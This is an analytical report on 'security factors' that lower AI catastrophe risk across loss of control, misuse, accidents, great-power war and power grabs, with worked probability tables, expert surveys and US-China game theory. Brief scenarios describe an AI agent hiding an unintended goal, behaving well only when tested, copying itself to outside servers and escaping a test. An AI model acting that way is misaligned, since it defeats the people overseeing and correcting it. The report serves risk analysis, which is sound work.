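# Security factors that lower risk across AI catastrophe pathways

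## What a security factor is and which risks it must act on

A security factor is a condition that makes catastrophe less likely without targeting any one cause of it. Its opposite, a risk factor, makes catastrophe more likely without being the direct cause. Both terms come from the study of existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or in some other permanent way. The philosopher Toby Ord gave both terms their usual meaning in *The Precipice* (2020). They are useful for thinking about advanced AI because AI could lead to catastrophe in several quite different ways, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others.

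Building codes are a small-scale example of a security factor. A city that requires sound frames and usable staircases will lose fewer people in both earthquakes and fires, and officials don't have to predict which will come first. The same code does nothing about influenza. A badly drafted code can also do harm. For example, a rule requiring heavy locked doors to keep out burglars could trap people in a fire.

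### Ord's two terms

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) restates Ord's definition of a risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk in itself, but that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive such a war, but it could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of something worse. A security factor has the opposite effect, so the risk falls as the factor increases.

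Ord took the idea from global health, where he used to work. Researchers there sort ill health by disease, but they also ask how much of it would vanish if nobody smoked. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord asked how far total existential risk would fall if great-power war were ruled out for a century. He guessed about a tenth. He put the total risk at one in six, so ruling out such a war would remove roughly a one-in-sixty chance of existential catastrophe, far more than the entire risk from asteroids. These are one philosopher's rough estimates, and the tenth doesn't come from a model. The exercise does show that a factor and a direct risk can be measured on the same scale.

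The contributions of different factors may not add up to the total, because factors overlap. If pressing one button had already ended war, a second button that ended arms races would reduce risk by less than it would have on its own, since part of the danger from arms races is that they lead to war.

Ord also called the idea dangerous. Almost anything good for a society, such as better education, might count as a security factor, and he worried that people would take this as permission to do general good works that many others already support instead of addressing specific, neglected risks. Anyone proposing a security factor should therefore explain which risk it lowers and how.

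### Five pathways from AI to catastrophe

There is no agreed way to classify the dangers of AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen distinguish misuse and accidents from structural risks, which arise when AI changes the environment in which people and states act. A finer division into five pathways, or causal routes from advanced AI to catastrophe, separates dangers that call for different protection.

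Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and nobody can correct or stop them any longer. In one scenario, a company's research agent acquires an unintended goal during training, and no one notices. It behaves well whenever it recognises a test, copies itself to outside servers, and acts openly only once it can no longer be shut down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44 percent of the vote six months earlier, up from 36 percent in 1970, but this did not help him once the armed forces turned against him. The comparison illustrates how short the warning might be, but it is not evidence of how likely such an event is. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on research published before December 2025,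 judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it. They also reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence that a model is safe.

Misuse covers people outside government, alone or in small groups, who use AI deliberately to cause mass harm. The scenario that comes up most is biological: a few people with little laboratory training get a model to guide them through making a dangerous pathogen, and then release it. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices in this way, Bengio and colleagues found. How far the practical difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds such people back was hard to say. Intent matters a great deal here. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord put the existential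 risk over the next century at about one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 from natural ones, largely because evolution does not select a disease for killing everybody and a human designer might. (The larger figure includes the weapons programmes of states, so only part of it is misuse in the sense used here.)

An accident happens when an AI system fails in a place where failure does serious harm. It requires neither a malicious user nor a system with aims of its own. Suppose AI agents balance the load on a continent's electricity grid. They could mistake a faulty sensor reading for a real surge, disconnect one region, overload its neighbours, and black out most of the network before an engineer can respond. Unlike in a loss of control, people can still switch the agents off afterwards, but by then hospitals are running on generators. Bengio and colleagues single out agents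 as a heightened risk because the more a system does by itself, the harder it is for a human to step in before the damage is done.

Great-power war is Ord's standard example of a risk factor, and it is also a catastrophe that AI could lead to. If a government came to believe that its rival was months away from AI that would make the government's nuclear deterrent worthless, it might bomb the rival's data centres before then. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that even the belief in an AI arms race can do harm, by discouraging cooperation and safety precautions and by raising the chance of armed conflict. Great-power war therefore belongs on the list of pathways, but it is also still a risk factor, because a government at war has less patience for testing. In a later update to his book, Ord said the chance of nuclear war had risen since he wrote it.

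In a power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize or entrench control over a state or the world without legitimate authority. The Chilean generals needed soldiers who would follow them, but a president with an army made up largely of autonomous drones might need only the passwords to stay in power after losing an election. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over an automated military, including hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyberattack. It also points out that a dictator whose AI systems ran the key functions of the state would no longer depend on other people to run them. At the extreme, one country, company or person could end up with nearly all the power in the world.

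### A narrower use of the same phrase

In writing on AI safety, "security factors" often has a more specialised meaning, which comes from Joe Carlsmith. He works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes on this subject in his own name. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the factors are three abilities needed to build highly capable AI without losing control of it. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

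A simple model connects the three factors by placing the power of AI systems on a single scale. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation determines where the frontier is relative to the range's limit, and capability restraint keeps the frontier from passing that limit. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of poisonous slime. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a flashlight to find it, and the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Competition makes this harder, because a careful developer cannot protect anyone from a careless one whose frontier has left its safety range.

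Carlsmith built this model for loss of control, and it does not transfer neatly to the other pathways. Much of safety progress, for example, consists of getting AI systems to reliably do what their operators intend, which the dictator in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would also want. Such work may reduce the risk of losing control of AI but leave a power grab as likely as before, or more so. This report therefore uses "security factor" in Ord's wider sense from here on. Capability restraint is also a candidate in that sense, and risk evaluation overlaps with what governments can find out about AI. Safety progress mostly does not qualify because it targets one cause, although Carlsmith includes some work under it, such as better cybersecurity for the world at large, that would also help against human attackers.

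Carlsmith's fourth factor, "backdrop capacity", is a catch-all that covers a civilization's wealth, health, wisdom and the quality of its institutions. He doubts that people concerned with safety should focus on it, because its influence on loss of control is so diffuse. Ord had much the same worry about education.

### The candidate conditions

Eight conditions come up most often as security factors for AI, and all of them are more specific than backdrop capacity:

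- Stable relations between the great powers, above all the United States and China, make war less likely and ease the pressure to rush AI systems into use.
- The capacity of states to act together lets governments verify one another's promises about AI and respond jointly when something goes wrong.
- Government visibility is what a government can reliably learn, including before release, about the capabilities, safeguards and incidents of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems built on them.
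- Strong information security protects AI research from theft and sabotage, and with it the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run and alter it.
- Authority limits are rules or technical barriers that stop an AI system from taking a class of decisions, such as firing a weapon, without a human.
- AI-enabled defence uses AI to find and fix weaknesses, or to detect and stop attacks, before attackers can exploit them.
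- Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks caused by AI.
- Slower development and spread combines capability restraint with slower diffusion, the passage of a capability from its first developer to other developers and users.

A single condition can affect several pathways because the pathways have steps in common. For example, a president can misuse an automated army, a terrorist can hack it, an AI system with unintended goals can turn it on its owners, and a software fault can start a battle that nobody ordered. An authority limit that requires a human to approve any attack helps prevent all four, at least as long as the human is free to refuse, because it restricts what both people and AI systems can make the army do.

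Capability restraint reduces the number of dangerous systems in existence, and a model that nobody has built cannot escape, malfunction or reach people who would misuse it. Information security and slower diffusion limit how many people can obtain the systems that do exist. Government visibility gives earlier warning, which helps only if a government acts on it. Resilience reduces the damage when prevention fails, whatever the cause. For example, a hospital that can run for two weeks without the grid is equally prepared for an outage caused by a saboteur or by a software fault.

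### Two questions for every candidate

The first test for each condition is whether it lowers risk on each pathway. Stability between the United States and China should make war less likely, but it probably would not stop a lone attacker with a pathogen. Strong security around model weights makes them harder for outsiders to steal, but it does much less to stop an executive with lawful access from misusing them.

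The other question is whether the condition makes any pathway worse. Answering either question means comparing the chance of catastrophe with and without the condition, one pathway at a time. Carlsmith supports putting humanity in a position to restrain AI development, but he lists several ways restraint could backfire. It could cede ground to authoritarian governments. It raises the risk of great-power war if states enforce it with cyberattacks or bombs. His greatest concern is that many international versions tend to bring AI development under fewer organizations or people. This centralization can keep dangerous systems away from terrorists while making a power grab easier for whoever is left in charge. For some kinds of restraint, Carlsmith finds it unclear whether the overall effect would be good or bad once he accounts for concentrated power.

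## How to test whether a condition lowers risk on every pathway

An analyst can compare the chance of catastrophe with and without a condition in six steps:

1. State the condition, its present level and the level it might reach. Fix what counts as a catastrophe, and over how many years.
2. Estimate the risk on each pathway at the present level.
3. Estimate each risk again at the improved level, changing only what the condition itself would change.
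4. Look for any pathway whose risk rises.
5. Combine the pathways into one total for each level.
6. Vary the guesses and see whether the answer changes.

The result is Ord's measure of a factor, which is the difference in total risk between two levels of it. If X is a catastrophe, f0 the present level and f1 the improved level, the measure is

Pr(X | f0) − Pr(X | f1)

where Pr(X | f0) is the probability of X when the condition stands at f0. A positive result means that moving from f0 to f1 lowers total risk. Ord's guess about a century without great-power war has this form, with today's chance of war as one level and no war as the other.

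The analyst has to name both levels of the condition being compared, because increasing it doesn't always lower risk. Ord allows for variables that lower risk over part of their range and raise it over another. Economic growth may be one, since it could protect a poor world but bring dangerous technologies sooner in a rich one.

The definition of catastrophe also has to stay fixed. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of estimates of existential hazards, notes that some studies estimate the chance of extinction while others use a lower bar, such as the collapse of civilisation. If the "before" figure measured the chance of collapse and the "after" figure measured the chance of extinction, risk could appear to fall only because the definition had changed.

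Step 3 counts only reductions in the risk itself, which are easy to confuse with reductions in the estimated risk. Ord illustrates the difference with climate change. People's efforts had lowered the emissions they were on course to produce, which made the world safer. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide, to between 2.5 and 4 degrees. This made extreme warming seem less likely but didn't change the climate. Similarly, if inspectors examine an AI model and find it harmless, their estimate of the risk falls, but the risk itself falls only if the inspection leads somebody to act differently.

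### A worked example with invented numbers

For example, an analyst might test information security as the condition and estimate the chance of catastrophe over twenty years. All the numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Pathway | Security as it is now | Better security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 4% | 3.6% |
| Misuse | 3% | 2% |
| Accidents | 1% | 1% |
| Great-power war | 2% | 1.9% |
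| Power grab | 3% | 2.8% |
| Total, if the pathways are independent | 12.4% | 10.8% |

Better security lowers the risk of misuse most, because it makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model and strip out its safeguards. The risk of losing control falls a little, since a system trying to copy itself to an outside server faces the same barriers as a thief. The risk of accidents doesn't change, because better security doesn't fix a faulty sensor on the electricity grid. The analyst also guesses that governments will have slightly fewer crises over sabotage, and that a would-be dictator outside the AI companies will find it slightly harder to steal the necessary tools.

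The first column adds up to 13%, which is slightly too high because it counts futures with two catastrophes twice. If the pathways are independent, the analyst multiplies the chances of escaping each one: 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.876. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 12.4%. The same calculation gives 10.8% for the second column. Ord's measure is the difference between the two, about 1.5 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

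No pathway's risk rises in this table, but the power-grab figure may be too low, because tight security could also help a small group inside a company or ministry hide what it is doing. With the other four risks at their improved levels, the total stays below 12.4% until the risk of a power grab reaches about 4.5%. Readers can therefore ask whether secrecy could raise that risk by half, from 3% to 4.5%, which is easier to argue about than whether security is good overall.

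The baseline guesses could all be badly wrong too. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's request that readers take his own estimates only as the right order of magnitude. He thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. If every entry in the table is three times larger, the total falls from 33.6% to 29.7%. If every entry is a third of its size, the total falls from 4.3% to 3.7%. The reduction therefore ranges from half a point to nearly four points, but it stays between 11 and 13 percent of the total. That share depends more on the guess about misuse. If better security left misuse at 3%, the original reduction of 1.5 points would shrink to 0.6.

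### When the pathways share causes

Independence is a convenient assumption and probably a false one. Hostility between the United States and China, for example, would make war more likely, but it would also push companies to skip tests and give generals a reason to automate. The marginal risks in the table can stay exactly the same while the total changes a good deal, depending on how often the catastrophes fall in the same possible future:

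| How the five catastrophes relate | Total now | Total with better security | Reduction in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No two ever happen in the same future | 13.0% | 11.3% | 1.7 |
| Independent | 12.4% | 10.8% | 1.5 |
| One future in five is tense, with triple the average risks; the rest have half the average | 11.8% | 10.4% | 1.4 |
| All the risk lies in the tense fifth | 10.1% | 9.1% | 1.0 |
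| Complete overlap: the less likely catastrophes happen only in futures that also contain the likeliest one | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.4 |

(The reductions come from unrounded totals.)

Stronger correlation makes better security look less valuable, because preventing a theft doesn't help if a war would have ruined the future anyway. With complete overlap, only the reduction in loss-of-control risk matters, and the reduction in misuse risk adds no value, because loss of control is the most likely catastrophe and the others never happen without it.

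When a condition raises the risk on some pathway, the correlation between pathways can determine whether total risk rises or falls. Suppose secrecy raised the risk of a power grab to 4.3%. If the pathways are independent, total risk still falls slightly, from 12.4% to 12.2%. If they overlap completely, it rises from 4% to 4.3%. But if a condition raises the risk on no pathway and leaves the correlations unchanged, total risk cannot rise, whatever the correlations are. It therefore helps to check each pathway before combining them, because combining them takes much less guesswork if none has become riskier.

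Shared causes are also the hardest thing to estimate. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) splits the danger from great-power war into separate causal chains, gives each step a probability, and arrives at a 1 to 2 percent chance of existential disaster before 2100. The model leaves out tension that stops short of war because poppinfresh was too unsure of its net effect to give it a number. Such tension might raise risk by discouraging cooperation and speeding up new weapons, or lower it by encouraging defensive technology and making countries' policies less alike, so that one mistake does not happen everywhere at once. Leaving out an unknown effect seems right to me, but the total then counts that effect as zero.

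### What expert judgement can supply

The numbers in such a table have to come largely from judgement, because records of past AI catastrophes can't supply them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgements with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

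"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. This threshold is far lower than existential catastrophe. A cyberattack that killed nobody would meet it if it caused more than $100 billion in losses.

The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In the first, organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. AI with dangerous capabilities was highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and power centralization at 18%. In the second scenario, organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%, and the estimate for competitive dynamics,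 meaning a race among developers or states, fell from 16.6% to 7%. Power centralization was still at 11%, and all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance. One expert said power centralization is hard to reduce because the organizations developing AI are often also best placed to capture its benefits.

These figures can't be added up to give the probability of a catastrophe, because 24 risks of at least 5% each would total at least 120%. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to conclude even that at least one catastrophe is likely. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

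The test needs two levels of a single condition, but the two scenarios differ by a bundle of unnamed measures. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The answers are evidence that experts expect effort to help, but they can't show how much of the help would come from any one measure, such as information security. The categories also don't match the five pathways. War between great powers has no category of its own, and "power centralization" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the 11% is not an estimate of the chance of a power grab.

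A narrower study comes much closer to what the test requires. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They were asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. When the experts were asked to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize live influenza virus, the median rose to 1.25%.

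Next they kept that capability and added safeguards. AI companies would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to screen their customers and orders. The median fell to 0.4%. By Ord's measure, the safeguards lowered the risk by 0.85 percentage points a year, about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. This estimate applies only to a world where AI already has the dangerous capability.

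The comparison is clean because only the safeguards change between the last two figures, but it covers only one pathway. The experts did not say whether keeping the best models private would make a power grab easier, and someone would have to estimate that separately before calling the package a security factor.

### Forecasts of events without precedent

People become good forecasters by making many predictions and finding out which were wrong. No one has had that practice with AI takeovers or AI-assisted coups. Saeri and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Their panelists were AI risk specialists with no proven forecasting record, and experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. Earlier research found that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of AI catastrophe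 by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. They defined catastrophe more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, so their estimates don't directly contradict the panel's, but the gap is still a concern.

Most participants in the biological study expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so as of April 2025. The median expert had said that this capability would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic to 1.5%. This error about timing doesn't prove that the 1.5% was wrong, but it is a reason to doubt any "present level" that rests on experts' sense of what AI can do.

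Experts also disagree in a way that more data may not resolve. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool that people will be able to control and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Asked to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Only about ten safety researchers took part, and just a tenth of those invited replied, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. If the split is real, however, averaging the two groups' views gives a figure that few experts in either group would accept.

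The test depends more on whether a condition raises or lowers a risk than on how large the risk is. In the invented table, someone from the first camp might put loss of control at 0.1%, and someone from the second might put it at 40%. If better security cuts either figure by a tenth and the other rows stay as they are in the table, the first person's total falls from 8.8% to 7.6% and the second's from 45.2% to 40.8%. Both can support better security while still disagreeing about AI.

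This reply works only if the condition doesn't raise risk on any pathway. If a pause in AI development lowered the risk of losing control by a tenth but raised the risk of war by one percentage point, the same two people would reach opposite conclusions, and choosing between them would depend on the numbers that nobody can check. The reliability objection therefore still mostly applies to conditions that lower one risk but raise another.

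Analysts can still make the guesses easier to examine. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* turns the results of capability tests into an estimate of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed it, and each gave a low, a middle and a high figure. Critics of such an estimate can dispute a particular assumption instead of just the total. New evidence can help too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the results of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices and saw one another's predictions. This doesn't show that their estimates became more accurate, but they had at least changed them in response to an experiment.

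Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe until someone has thought of it, and that many of the possible harms from frontier AI may not have occurred to anyone. A table with five rows would leave those harms out. Their remedy borrows from terrorism insurance, where the US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across central Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner and the wind speed, though no such attack has happened.

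Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write detailed scenarios like this for AI and an independent team of underwriters to estimate their likelihood and cost, with the process repeated many times. This could also calm people, since a vague fear may look less likely once someone has written out every step it requires. So far they have supported the idea with a mathematical model but not with a trial. Their idea suggests a modest addition to the test, which is to have people who had no part in proposing a condition write a scenario in which it makes something worse before anyone concludes that it doesn't.

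### Whose safety the total measures

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the field's definition of existential risk as the loss of future value, arguing that researchers who use it have already adopted one group's view of what is valuable. They would study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethical questions of what would be bad about extinction and which forms of society are good. They also criticise models that simply list threats and warn of "response risk", the danger created by responding to a risk.

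People may disagree about whether a condition has improved something as broad as "security" or "stability". If a government watched every laboratory and data centre, misuse might well fall and officials could honestly report that total risk had gone down, but the people under surveillance might describe the result differently. The experts who supply the risk estimates are also unrepresentative of those people. Of the 211 Delphi panel members whose region Saeri and colleagues list, 167 came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them.

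Keeping power grabs as a separate pathway answers part of the objection, because a measure that protects people by putting them at a ruler's mercy then counts as raising risk on that pathway. Publishing every row also helps, because a single total treats a one-point chance of permanent dictatorship as equal to a one-point chance of a terrible accident, and many people would not. Saeri and colleagues had the same difficulty with their scale of harm, which put authoritarian lock-in on the same level as a million deaths, though they concede that it might belong nearer to 100 million. A reader who agrees can give the power-grab row more weight and recalculate the total, but only if the analyst has published the rows. Neither step gives the people most exposed to the risk a say in whether the measure goes ahead.

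## Keeping relations between the United States and China stable

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI. When their governments expect a conflict, each has reason to develop AI faster, put it to military use sooner and tell the other side less, all of which raise risk even if no war follows. Relations can be stable without being friendly, as long as neither government expects an attack soon and each can quickly find out what the other is doing in a crisis.

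### How tension affects each pathway

Loss of control becomes more likely because developers have less time for safety work. Suppose an American company's new model behaves deceptively in a few tests, and the company wants three months to find out why. If officials in Washington believe a Chinese laboratory is two months behind, they will probably press the company to carry on. The company could instead do what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", where a developer that is ahead slows down and uses the time to work on safety, but a two-month lead would give it at most two of the three months it wants.

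Tension between the two countries makes accidents more likely by hurrying AI into military use, and it makes their consequences worse. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report about a near miss that spring, during the war between the United States and Iran. An intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing about the incident. If the story is right, a chatbot's mistake nearly caused an armed confrontation between two nuclear powers. If the ship had belonged to a country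 on good terms with the United States, such as Norway, the same mistake would probably have led to a phone call instead of a military operation.

Stable relations have a weaker effect on misuse, but they still help. Governments that distrust each other are slow to share warnings about dangerous models, partly because a warning reveals what they can detect.

Tension between the two countries can also help someone seize power at home. A president who announces that China is weeks away from AI that would give it a decisive advantage could put the leading laboratories under direct command, classify their work and dismiss anyone who objects as a security risk. Even if the president and most voters sincerely believed the warning, a few people would end up controlling frontier AI, and hardly anyone outside could see what they did with it.

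### How much risk a war would add

Stephen Clare, who published his model of great-power war as poppinfresh, counted the United States, China, India and Russia as great powers and gave these estimates for the period to 2100:

| Event | Clare's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| A serious, direct conflict between great powers | about 35% |
| A war that kills more people than the Second World War | about 10% |
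| A war that kills everyone | 0.1% to 1% |
| An existential disaster due to great-power war | 1% to 2% |

The last figure is higher than the one above it because a war could ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. Civilization might never recover, or the survivors might be too weak to withstand a later disaster.

For nuclear weapons to cause the disaster, somebody must use them in the war, which nuclear powers have been very reluctant to do since 1945. The explosions must then cause a nuclear winter, when smoke blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez had put the chance of a severe nuclear winter at about 11% after a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. Clare lowered this to perhaps 5% because scientists dispute the climate research behind it. Weapons that nobody has invented yet could also cause the disaster. The Second World War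 killed about 3% of the world's population, so a war would have to be some thirty times as severe to kill everyone. But the historian Ian Morris guessed that Western countries' capacity to make war grew fiftyfold during the twentieth century, and Clare could not rule out another such jump.

Dividing Clare's 1–2% total risk by the 35% chance of a serious great-power war gives a 3–6% chance that such a war ends in existential disaster. Halving the chance of war would lower existential risk by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points, if the wars avoided were as dangerous as the rest. Ord guessed that a century without great-power war would lower existential risk by about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. This is close to Clare's total, but Clare built on Ord's framework, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Clare also expected some of his step estimates to change by a factor of ten with more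 research.

Clare's model leaves out tension short of war. This is a large gap for AI, because fear of war is enough to cause rushed testing and early military adoption. The nuclear precedent suggests that this fear can matter a great deal. Scientists invented the bomb during a war, but the superpowers built up their arsenals, submarines and intercontinental missiles afterwards, while each feared the other. The value of good relations could be well above Clare's 1–2%, or below it if tension has enough useful side effects.

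### When an AI race is a stag hunt

Carlsmith argues that the AI race, often described as a prisoner's dilemma, could instead be a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither betrayed. In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each should go for the stag only if they expect the other to help.

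In Carlsmith's example, two countries could each rush to build superintelligent AI. You believe the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes. These numbers are only illustrative. To compare the choices, suppose that if humanity survives, a world led by your country is worth 1, a world led by the rival 0.5 and a shared order 0.75, while extinction is worth 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

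| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | half of 0.50 + half of 0.20 = 0.35 |

A country does better by matching its rival, since rushing yields 0.35 rather than 0.20 if the rival rushes, and holding back yields 0.675 rather than 0.50 if the rival holds back. When the rival faces the same payoffs, mutual restraint is stable without anyone to enforce it, but unfortunately a race is also stable.

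Which outcome the two countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these values, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 46% chance that its rival will too. Talks and inspections can raise each side's estimate of that chance. Carlsmith warns that the estimate can also fall, because a country that loudly assumes its opponent will defect gives the opponent a reason to defect.

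Hostility can turn the same race into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose you come to think a world led by the rival would be as bad as extinction, so you value it at 0 and a shared order at 0.5. Mutual restraint is now worth 0.45 to you, but rushing ahead of a restrained rival is still worth 0.50, so you should rush whatever the rival does. If both countries rush, each gets only 0.25. The extinction risks have not changed. If you value a shared order halfway between a world led by the rival and one led by your own country, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma when you value the rival-led world at less than a ninth of your own. Tension therefore does damage in two ways, because it makes each side expect betrayal and dread the other's success.

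The result can also fail if leaders hold mistaken beliefs. A leader who thinks racing carries almost no risk of extinction will rush regardless, and Carlsmith points out that such a leader may not want both sides to slow down. Restraint must also make AI sufficiently safer. If going slowly cut the risk only to 40%, mutual restraint would be worth 0.45 in the original table, and rushing would again be the better choice.

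In a more hopeful case, each country's AI could fail independently of the other's. If both countries rush and both finish, the chance that neither system kills everyone is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Racing is then worth 0.15 to a country, less than the 0.20 from standing aside, so it does better by holding back even if its rival doesn't. No government knows which of these cases it is in. Governments also can't respond to restraint they can't see, which is why verification matters so much.

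### What the two governments can do

Leaders can settle in an hour what their officials have argued over for months. But the result may depend on two people, and a stable relationship has to outlast both of them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Donald Trump assuring Xi Jinping that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

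Military crisis lines let commanders ask about a collision or an unexplained launch before they respond to it, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence chiefs.

An AI incident channel is meant for warning the other government about AI incidents that nobody ordered. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and starts probing the computers of a Chinese electricity utility. To Beijing, this looks like an American attack. Washington could promptly tell Beijing that nobody ordered the probing, describe the agent's methods and explain how to block it. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The message is therefore more credible if it includes technical details that the utility's engineers can check, and if Washington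 has a record of honest alerts about smaller incidents.

A narrow agreement covers one action that both sides would rather avoid. In 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gives up much by making a promise like this, so it is easy to make but may not change much.

The remaining option is to deter states from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would start with covert cyberattacks on training and, if necessary, go as far as bombing data centres. The prospect of this sabotage is meant to stop any state from trying. Carlsmith mentions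 a cooperative version, in which states deliberately build data centres that are vulnerable to attack, so that each can stop the other if an agreement breaks down.

In a 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the comparison between threatening sabotage and nuclear deterrence. One difference is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage means striking first, based on intelligence about what a training run will produce. From outside, a bid for dominance may look just like work on a commercial model. Sabotage might also fail, since a developer can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere. Fear of it would give both countries a reason to hide their data centres and finish quickly. The threat might still discourage a reckless sprint, which would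 lower the risk of losing control of AI, but it would do so by raising the risk of war. I think it would be dangerous unless the two governments had first agreed on what would provoke an attack.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

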